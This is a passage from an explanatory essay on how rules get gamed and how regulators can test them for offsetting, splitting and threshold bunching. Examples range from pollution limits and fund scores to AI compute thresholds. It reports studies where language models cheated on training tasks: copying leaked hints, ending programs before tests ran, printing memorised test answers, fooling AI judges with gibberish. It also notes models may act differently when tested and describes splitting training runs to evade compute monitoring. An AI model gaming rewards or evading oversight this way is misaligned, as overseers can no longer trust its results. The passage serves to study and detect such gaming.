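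A limit on effects goes further by restricting the harm itself, or something close to it. A regulator could limit the concentration of poison in the town's air and let the company decide how to meet that limit. Removing poison at another site wouldn't lower the concentration in the town, and neither would creating four new subsidiaries. The regulator needs monitors that the company can't influence, because otherwise the company could clean only the air around the sensors.

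When ten plants share one valley, a monitor's readings don't show which one caused an excess. Harm can also be measured only after it happens. To prevent a rare disaster, the regulator would have to rely on the threat of making the company pay afterwards, which is weak if the company is small. Suppose a plant has $1 million in assets and a 1% chance each year of causing $100 million of damage. The expected damage is $1 million a year, but the owners can expect to pay only about $10,000 a year, so they have little reason to spend more than that on prevention. A large company can limit its liability in the same way by placing each dangerous plant in a separate subsidiary. Mandatory insurance would help, if an insurer could estimate the risk.

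### A fund score built to resist gaming

Designers can also start with the manipulations they want to rule out and derive a formula from them. Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues did this for investment funds in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures* (2007). Investors often rank funds by the *Sharpe ratio*, which managers can raise without any skill. The ratio is the average return above the safe interest rate divided by the standard deviation of that return.

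*Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data* (Rácz, 2019) describes two ways a fund manager can manipulate performance measures. A manager who starts with a lucky gain can move everything into safe assets for the rest of the period, which preserves the gain and lowers the measured risk. A manager can also sell insurance against an unlikely event and put the money in safe assets. If the event doesn't happen, the fund has a positive return with no measured variation, and its Sharpe ratio is infinite.

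Rácz summarises four requirements for the new measure. It had to give each fund a single score. That score had to depend on percentage returns rather than the fund's size. A manager with no special information must not be able to expect a better score by departing from the market benchmark, but a manager with such information should be able to. The measure also had to agree with standard conditions for market equilibrium.

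These requirements lead to a score that rises with returns, counts a loss more heavily than an equal gain, treats each period separately and has the form of a power function:

Θ = 1/((1 − ρ)Δt) · ln[ (1/T) Σₜ ((1 + rₜ)/(1 + r_fₜ))^(1−ρ) ].

Here rₜ is the fund's return in period t, r_fₜ is the safe rate, T is the number of periods and Δt is the length of each in years. The number ρ sets how heavily losses count and is usually between 2 and 4. The result is the guaranteed annual return above the safe rate that would earn the same score. Treating periods separately removes the reward for reducing risk after a lucky start, because an early gain doesn't change how much a later return adds to the sum.

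Suppose a fund that sells disaster insurance beats the safe rate by 1% a month for 99 months and then loses half its value. Its average monthly return is still 0.49% above the safe rate, and its annual Sharpe ratio is 0.33. With ρ = 3, its manipulation-proof score is −6.3% a year. After 99 months, however, the score would have been +11.9%, the same as for a fund that had earned its 1% a month without any risk, because the formula penalises only losses already in the record.

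Under the formula, managers can still improve their score by falsely smoothing the returns they report, although Rácz writes that they can't. With ρ = 3 and a safe rate of zero, a fund that gains 10% in one month and loses 10% in the next scores −18% a year. If it reports the same overall loss as two equal monthly losses of 0.5%, it scores −6%. An auditor therefore still has to check the monthly figures.

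*Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* proves that managers with no skill can game any fee meant to reward superior performance and collect a sizable part of the money intended for skilled managers. They can do this even if investors delay the fee, reclaim it after losses or impose penalties. An investor can use the manipulation-proof score to compare funds, but can't rely on a bonus based on it to attract only skilled managers.

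### Eight designs for the plant

The next table applies the main designs to the plant beside the town. The original rule sets a net limit of 10 units a day for each company, averaged over the week, with a duty to clean up any reported leak. Each row changes only the named feature of that rule. "Closed" means that the plant can no longer use the route to comply, or pay less, while the danger stays the same.

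| Design | Offsetting | Splitting | Averaging | Substitution | Avoiding the trigger | Useful conduct it may prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count each day's overshoot | open | open | closed | open | open | Harmless variation from day to day |
| Give no credit for removal elsewhere | closed | open | open | open | open | Cleaning up a shared lake |
| Replace the limit with an equal charge on every unit released | closed | closed | open | open | open | Very small releases that do no harm |
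| Add up companies with one owner | open | partly closed | open | open | open | Separate plants that affect different people |
| Limit all chemicals by toxicity | open | open | open | partly closed | open | Use of safe chemicals that nobody has tested |
| Have outsiders inspect for leaks on surprise dates | open | open | open | open | mostly closed | Exempting small plants from inspections |
| Add a general anti-avoidance rule | partly closed | partly closed | partly closed | partly closed | partly closed | Honest but unusual plans |
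| Limit the concentration in the town's air at all times | closed | closed | closed | partly closed | mostly closed | A new plant, once the air is at its limit |

The equal charge leaves averaging open because releasing 50 units on Monday costs as much as releasing 10 on each weekday. A higher rate for large daily releases would fix that, but the rate would have to depend on the total from all companies on the site. Otherwise, splitting a release among companies would reduce the charge again. The concentration limit closes the most routes because it measures something closest to the harm. It leaves substitution partly open because the monitors detect only certain chemicals.

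A regulator can combine several rows, but the entries in the last column also add up. A gross daily limit on every chemical, with no exemptions and no credit for repairs, would close four routes but also shut down the lakeside purifier and the one-unit workshop. To keep both open, the regulator could credit removal from the same lake and exempt sites below 2.5 units. It would then have to verify the removal and keep checking that a new subsidiary still costs more than the extra allowance is worth.

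## How can a rule be tested for offsetting?

Compliance records don't reveal offsetting. A plant that releases 50 units of poison and removes 40 elsewhere reports a net 10, and so does a plant that releases only 10. To tell them apart, a tester has to change the rule or the plant's circumstances and see how the harm changes. Regulators can do this in a trial, in a simulation or sometimes on paper before they rely on a rule. Once the rule is in force, they can also look for signs of evasion in the records of everyone it covers.

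### Remove the rule

The most direct test compares the harm with and without the rule, keeping everything else the same. The plant earns $8,000 for each unit it releases and can remove a unit elsewhere for $3,000. It releases 50 units a day with or without a net limit of 10, so the rule prevents none of these releases. If removal cost $9,000 a unit, the plant would release 10 units a day under the rule and 50 without it, so the rule would prevent 40.

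Other conditions are hard to hold constant when testing a rule. If falling demand reduces releases just as the regulator introduces the rule, a before-and-after comparison will make the rule look responsible for the drop. In a better trial, the regulator picks 20 of 40 similar plants at random and applies the rule only to them. If releases drop from 50 units to 30 in both groups, the rule did not cause the drop.

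Suspending an existing rule can mislead in the opposite direction. A plant that spent millions on a cleaner process because of the rule won't remove it for a one-month trial. Its release stays at 10, so the rule appears to have no effect.

AI developers can train agents with and without a rule and compare their behaviour, as researchers did with penalised and unpenalised agents in gridworlds. They have to repeat the training many times because two agents can learn different behaviour by chance.

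### Make offsetting expensive or impossible

If a plant relies on offsetting, its release should fall when the tester takes the offset away.

| What the tester changes | Units released | Units removed elsewhere | Net count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (removal costs $3,000) | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Removal costs $6,000 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Removal costs $9,000 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Removal earns no credit | 10 | 0 | 10 |

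The last two rows show that 40 units of the plant's earlier compliance came from offsetting. A tester who stopped at $6,000, the second row, would see no change and miss this, because at that amount the plant still earns more by offsetting than by cutting its release.

The plant may also switch to another way of meeting the rule. If it loses the credit and forms five subsidiaries, the town still receives 50 units, and a tester who looked only at the release would conclude that the plant had never offset anything. The tester should therefore also track the removals, which drop from 40 to zero.

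Sometimes the harm rises, as it did when a gross limit led the lakeside plant to shut down its purifier. That increase means the offset had been protecting the fish.

Pakistan's corporate tax contains a natural version of this test. A company pays tax on either its profit or its turnover, whichever gives the larger bill. Profit is a net figure, so a company can lower it by inventing costs, but this doesn't lower its turnover. *Production versus Revenue Efficiency with Limited Tax Capacity* (Best, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2015) studied how companies cluster around the point where the tax switches between profit and turnover. It estimated that taxing turnover reduced evasion by up to 60 to 70% of corporate income. Inventing costs is false reporting, not vacuous compliance, but the same comparison could expose a genuine offset.

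*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) applied this test to language models trained on mathematics and programming tasks that contained loopholes, such as a hint in the prompt that gave away the answer. It counted a response as cheating if it earned the reward with the loophole in place and failed without it. For the hints, the researchers replaced the right answer with a wrong one instead of deleting it. This is stricter because it can also catch a model that copied the hint but could have solved the problem without it. However, it could wrongly count a model as cheating if the model solved the problem and then trusted the hint over its own result.

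Another version makes honest success impossible. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) gave a model 103 programming problems whose tests contained wrong answers, so that a correct program would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran, or by recognising the test inputs and printing the answers listed in the tests. The model's instructions hinted at these tricks, so the experiment doesn't measure how readily a model would think of them without a hint. As a control, the researchers also trained models in a patched copy of the environment.

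A tester could likewise fix the plant's production at 50 units a day. If the plant still reports a net 10, it must be using a loophole.

### Split and merge the activity

A tester can often do this test on paper by keeping the total release in a town the same and changing only who releases it. If the limit is 10 units per company, one company that releases 50 units breaks it, and so do two companies that release 25 each, but five companies that release 10 each all comply. The town's air is the same in every case, so the verdict depends on how the release is divided among companies.

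A test with only two equal parts would have missed the fault. A tester needs to try different numbers of parts, unequal parts and different kinds of ownership. For example, a rule that counts wholly owned subsidiaries together passes when the plant owns all of each company but may fail when it owns 49%.

A changed verdict isn't always a fault, because five companies in five towns expose each person to less poison than five in one town.

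The European Commission's one-third criterion for modified AI models fails this test, as the earlier chain of four companies showed.

### Search for the worst compliant plan

The earlier tests check routes that the tester already has in mind. A search by a strong optimiser can find others. It looks for the action a that will

maximise h(a) subject to m(a) ≤ L and U(a) ≥ U₀,

where h is the harm, m the counted quantity, L the limit and U the plant's profit. U₀ is what the plant would earn by honestly releasing 10 units a day. Without that condition, the search might return plans that no company would carry out.

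The table shows such a search over a five-day week. After each round, the regulator closes the route the optimiser found and runs the search again. The plant's equipment limits it to a total of 50 units of chemicals a day.

| Rule | Worst compliant plan | Weekly release | Highest daily release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net limit of 10 a day for each company, averaged over the week | Release 50 a day and remove 40 elsewhere | 250 | 50 |
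| Also gives no credit for removal | Five subsidiaries release 10 a day each | 250 | 50 |
| Also adds up companies with one owner | Release 10 of the listed chemical and 40 of an unlisted one each day | 250 | 50 |
| Also counts all chemicals by toxicity | Release 50 on Monday and nothing afterwards | 50 | 50 |
| Also applies the limit every day | Release 10 a day | 50 | 10 |

The first two repairs achieve nothing, because the plant has another route that does as much harm. The result also depends on how the tester measures harm. A tester who measured only the weekly release would rate the last two plans as equal and might never find the averaging.

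Language models can now run this kind of search on rules written in ordinary prose. Liu and colleagues trained a model that rediscovered 61% of the historical loopholes in old regulations, and they suggest that regulators use such training to stress-test a rule before it takes effect. In a simulation of airline ticket rules, one of the model's plans matched nine of the ten later amendments. Under US drug patent rules, the first gaps it found matched ones that Congress closed in 2003 and the Supreme Court narrowed in 2013. It then found gaps that Congress has debated but not closed.

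The same experiments show how hard the gaps are to close. Multiplying the penalties by up to 20 delayed the model's first discovery of a loophole but had little effect on how many it eventually found. When Liu and colleagues extended some runs from 10 rounds of patching to 100, the model kept finding new loopholes. Some of its later plans followed the wording of a patch but used the same trick, because the patch had banned a visible feature of the earlier plan without removing the incentive. When asked to review its own discoveries, the model recognised only 37% of them as exploitative.

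A search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a rule is sound, since this one missed 39% of the loopholes regulators already knew about. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) helps explain which ones a search will miss. It trained a small language model on mathematics problems and used AI judges to mark the answers. The judges sometimes accepted worthless answers, such as gibberish or a bare "Thought process:". In 5 of the 12 main runs, the trick that took over was neither the one the judges accepted most often nor the one the model was most inclined to try. Predicting which trick would take over required knowing both how often the judges accepted each one and how inclined the model was to try it. A search can therefore miss an obvious loophole because the optimiser rarely tries it.

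The model also exploited the judges only on hard problems, where a successful trick was worth about 2.6 times as much in training as on easy ones. So a tester should search under conditions in which the limit restricts what the agent would otherwise do. For example, an agent running a plant with orders for only 8 units a day would have no reason to look for a way around a limit of 10.

A search can also find faults in the simulation instead of the rule. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes agents that exploit a badly designed score from agents that exploit bugs in their environment, and notes that the boundary is fuzzy. To check whether their model was exploiting the simulator, Liu and colleagues tested whether it could tell which of two plans the simulator would score higher. It couldn't reliably tell, which suggests that it was exploiting the regulations rather than the simulator.

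### Check whether the duty ever arose

Suppose a plant must clean up every leak it reports, and it reports none from its 1,000 valves in a year. The tester changes the rule to require an impossible task for every reported leak, as a model checker would. The plant still passes because it reported no leaks, so its compliance with the original rule was vacuous. Bacchiani's vacuity score is the same kind of check, applied to trained agents.

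A vacuous pass may be harmless, because a well-maintained plant could really have no leaks. To find out, inspectors could measure 200 of the valves themselves. If 10 leak, the plant probably has about 50 leaks in all.

The check is also easy to pass. If the plant reports and repairs one leak, its compliance is no longer vacuous, even though it has ignored the other 49. Inspectors should compare the number of reports with the number they expect. They could secretly open 20 small, harmless leaks and see how many the staff report. If they report only one, the duty to repair probably covers about 5% of leaks.

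### Look for bunching after the rule takes effect

People who adjust their behaviour to stay below a threshold may leave an unusually large number of cases just under it, which economists call *bunching*. To measure it, economists sort cases into narrow bands, fit a smooth curve to the bands far from the threshold, and extend the curve to the bands near it to estimate how many cases those bands would contain without the threshold.

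Suppose the limit is 10 units and 1,000 plants report their releases. The curve predicts 50 plants between 9 and 10 units and 48 between 10 and 11, but the regulator finds 90 and 10. There are 40 more plants than expected just below the limit and 38 fewer just above it, so about 40 plants seem to have responded to the limit. They may have cut their releases, offset them or reported them falsely.

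*Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?* (Saez, 2010) looked for bunching in US tax returns at *kinks*, where the tax on each extra dollar changes. It found clear bunching at the first kink of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for people on low pay, but only among the self-employed. A simple model of tax evasion could explain this pattern.

Most safety thresholds are more like *notches*, where crossing the threshold imposes the whole burden at once. Suppose a country taxes incomes up to 100,000 rupees at 5%, and taxes the entire income of anyone who earns more at 7%. Someone who earns exactly 100,000 keeps 95,000, and would have to earn about 102,150 to keep as much at the higher rate. Nobody who understood the tax and could adjust freely would earn an amount in between, so a notch should produce a gap in the distribution of incomes just above the threshold, as well as a cluster at or just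 below it.

*Behavioral Responses to Notches* (Kleven and Waseem, 2012) found both in Pakistani tax records for 2006 to 2008. But about 90% of the wage earners in the ranges where earning less would have left them better off did not respond. If they had all been able and willing to adjust, the bunching would have been ten times larger. So a threshold can create a strong incentive to stay below it even when there is little bunching. When a reform in 2008 removed the notches for wage earners, the bunching disappeared, which is good evidence that the notches had caused it. *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities* (2013) presents the final version of the method.

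McCrary (2007), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, published in a journal the following year, turned the idea into a formal test. It fits a separate line to the bands on each side of the threshold, giving the most weight to the nearest ones, and compares the heights of the lines where they reach it:

θ = ln f₊ − ln f₋.

Here f₊ is the density of cases just above the threshold and f₋ the density just below. The standard error is approximately

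√[ (24/5) · (1/f₊ + 1/f₋) / (nh) ],

where n is the number of cases and h is how far from the threshold the test looks. If θ is more than about two standard errors from zero, the jump is unlikely to be chance.

McCrary tried the test on two sets of votes. The test showed no jump at the winning line in elections to the US House of Representatives, where a party can hardly arrange to win by a handful of votes. It showed strong evidence of manipulation in votes on bills inside the House, where members make deals and can see how colleagues voted.

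The density test misses manipulation that is equal in both directions. If teachers push some pupils just above a pass mark and an equal number just below it, the totals don't change. A small sample can also hide a jump. Fitzgerald (2024) reran 45 such tests with data from 36 publications and could not rule out a 50% jump at the threshold in over 44% of them.

The main objection to bunching estimates is that nobody can see what the numbers would have been without the threshold. In the example, the excess is 40 plants if the smooth curve is right. But if a common type of equipment happens to release 9.5 units, perhaps 85 plants would have been in that band anyway, and the excess is only 5. Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert (2021), in *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching*, credit Blomquist and Newey with proving that bunching at a kink can't by itself establish how strongly people respond. Bunching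 at a notch can, because the hole above the notch provides more evidence. *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches* (2022) criticizes the common practice of acknowledging this warning and then making the strongest assumption about the unseen numbers anyway, and recommends reporting a range of answers.

### Do AI developers stop just below the thresholds?

Nobody appears to have published a bunching study of AI training compute. Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP had 33 entries in about mid-2025, 25 of them with a numerical estimate of compute. None of the estimates was between 6.4 × 10²⁵ and 1.5 × 10²⁶, so there was no visible cluster just under 10²⁶. But only two estimates were above 10²⁶, and the list ends before California passed its law. The list also can't be used to check for a cluster under 10²⁵, because it leaves out models that Epoch AI believes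 are below that figure, including 22 that might be above it.

With so few models, a density test could detect only a very large jump. Suppose 60 models are spread evenly between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP on a logarithmic scale, and the test looks half an order of magnitude to each side of 10²⁵. By McCrary's formula, the standard error is 0.8, so the test could detect a jump only if the density just below the threshold were almost five times the density just above it. The smallest samples in McCrary's simulations had 1,000 cases. *Testing Continuity of a Density via g-order statistics* (Bugni and Canay, 2018) presents a test for situations with few cases near the threshold, but it would still need accurate figures.

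Those figures aren't public. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives even its "confident" figures a margin of error of three times, and its "speculative" ones about 31 times. Suppose 20 developers deliberately stopped at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If errors in the confident estimates followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the database would put about nine of those models above 10²⁵, and the data would no longer show a cluster just below it.

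A single judgement can also move a model across the compute threshold. Inflection AI's statement about its Inflection-2.5 model implied 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but Epoch AI recorded 10²⁵ because the model outperformed a predecessor that had used that much. When Epoch AI tested its method of inferring compute from benchmark scores, it estimated 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a model that had used 7.9 × 10²⁴.

The shortage of models may not last. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. A regulator would still need accurate figures from developers on both sides of the threshold, and those below it have no duty to notify anyone that they are close. Even a clear cluster just below the threshold would be ambiguous, because better algorithms can also bring a model under it.

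### Can cloud records reveal a divided training run?

Cloud companies have much better information than outside researchers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposed that cloud companies help regulators enforce rules on training. It noted that one company can fairly easily detect a training run spread over its own data centres, but that several companies would struggle to combine their data.

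Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that regulators could overcome this. They assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can train the most advanced models, and that these companies can record how much computing each job uses without seeing the customer's code or data. They also assume that the companies know who their customers are and share information about large jobs with one another or with a regulator, and that the developer wants to finish within about 18 months. They would count it as a success if evasion took three years or more, because the model would then be out of date.

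The cloud companies would flag every job that might be training, even if this caused false alarms. They or the regulator would then add together a customer's flagged jobs that could belong to a single run, and an inspector would follow up if the total crossed the threshold. This is the aggregation rule from banking, with one body able to see all the parts. Seferis and Fist say that cloud companies already collect most of the necessary records. The system for sharing them is only partly in place, and they think the main obstacle is political, since several countries would have to cooperate.

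They conclude that detection is probably feasible, but they reasoned from assumptions and did not test the method on real records, so its rates of missed runs and false alarms are unknown. They say the method fails if developers learn to train the parts of a model with almost no communication between them. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) finds that newer training methods have already made such splitting significantly more feasible, though its authors are unsure how likely anyone is to attempt it.

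*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) adds that the whole approach fails if cloud companies can't reliably recognise training on their own machines. It also regards developers who own their data centres as harder to monitor in theory than cloud customers. For those developers, no independent company keeps the records.

### Someone has to measure the harm separately

All of these tests require measuring the quantity of concern independently of the rule's count. Suppose a tester removes the plant's rule but looks only at the net count. The plant stops paying for removals, the net count jumps from 10 to 50, and the rule appears to have been preventing 40 units of poison a day. An air monitor in the town would have shown 50 units both before and after the rule was removed.

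Bunching below a threshold has the same limitation, because it doesn't show what people did to get there. Kleven and Waseem could partly overcome this in Pakistan, where employers report wages separately from workers' own tax returns. They compared the bunching in the two sets of figures and concluded that about two-thirds of the wage earners' response was a real change in earnings rather than just a change in reporting.

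Researchers who test language models on mathematics know the right answers, so they can compare a model's reward with its true performance. Compute thresholds are harder to test because the concern is how dangerous a model is, which researchers can't check against known answers. Tests of dangerous abilities provide some independent evidence, but a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

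Limiting harm directly may cost a regulator too much if it means monitoring the air around 1,000 plants. Monitors around 20 of them could be enough to show whether the net counts follow what people breathe. The regulator should choose those plants at random and keep the locations secret, so that nobody cleans only the air around the monitors.
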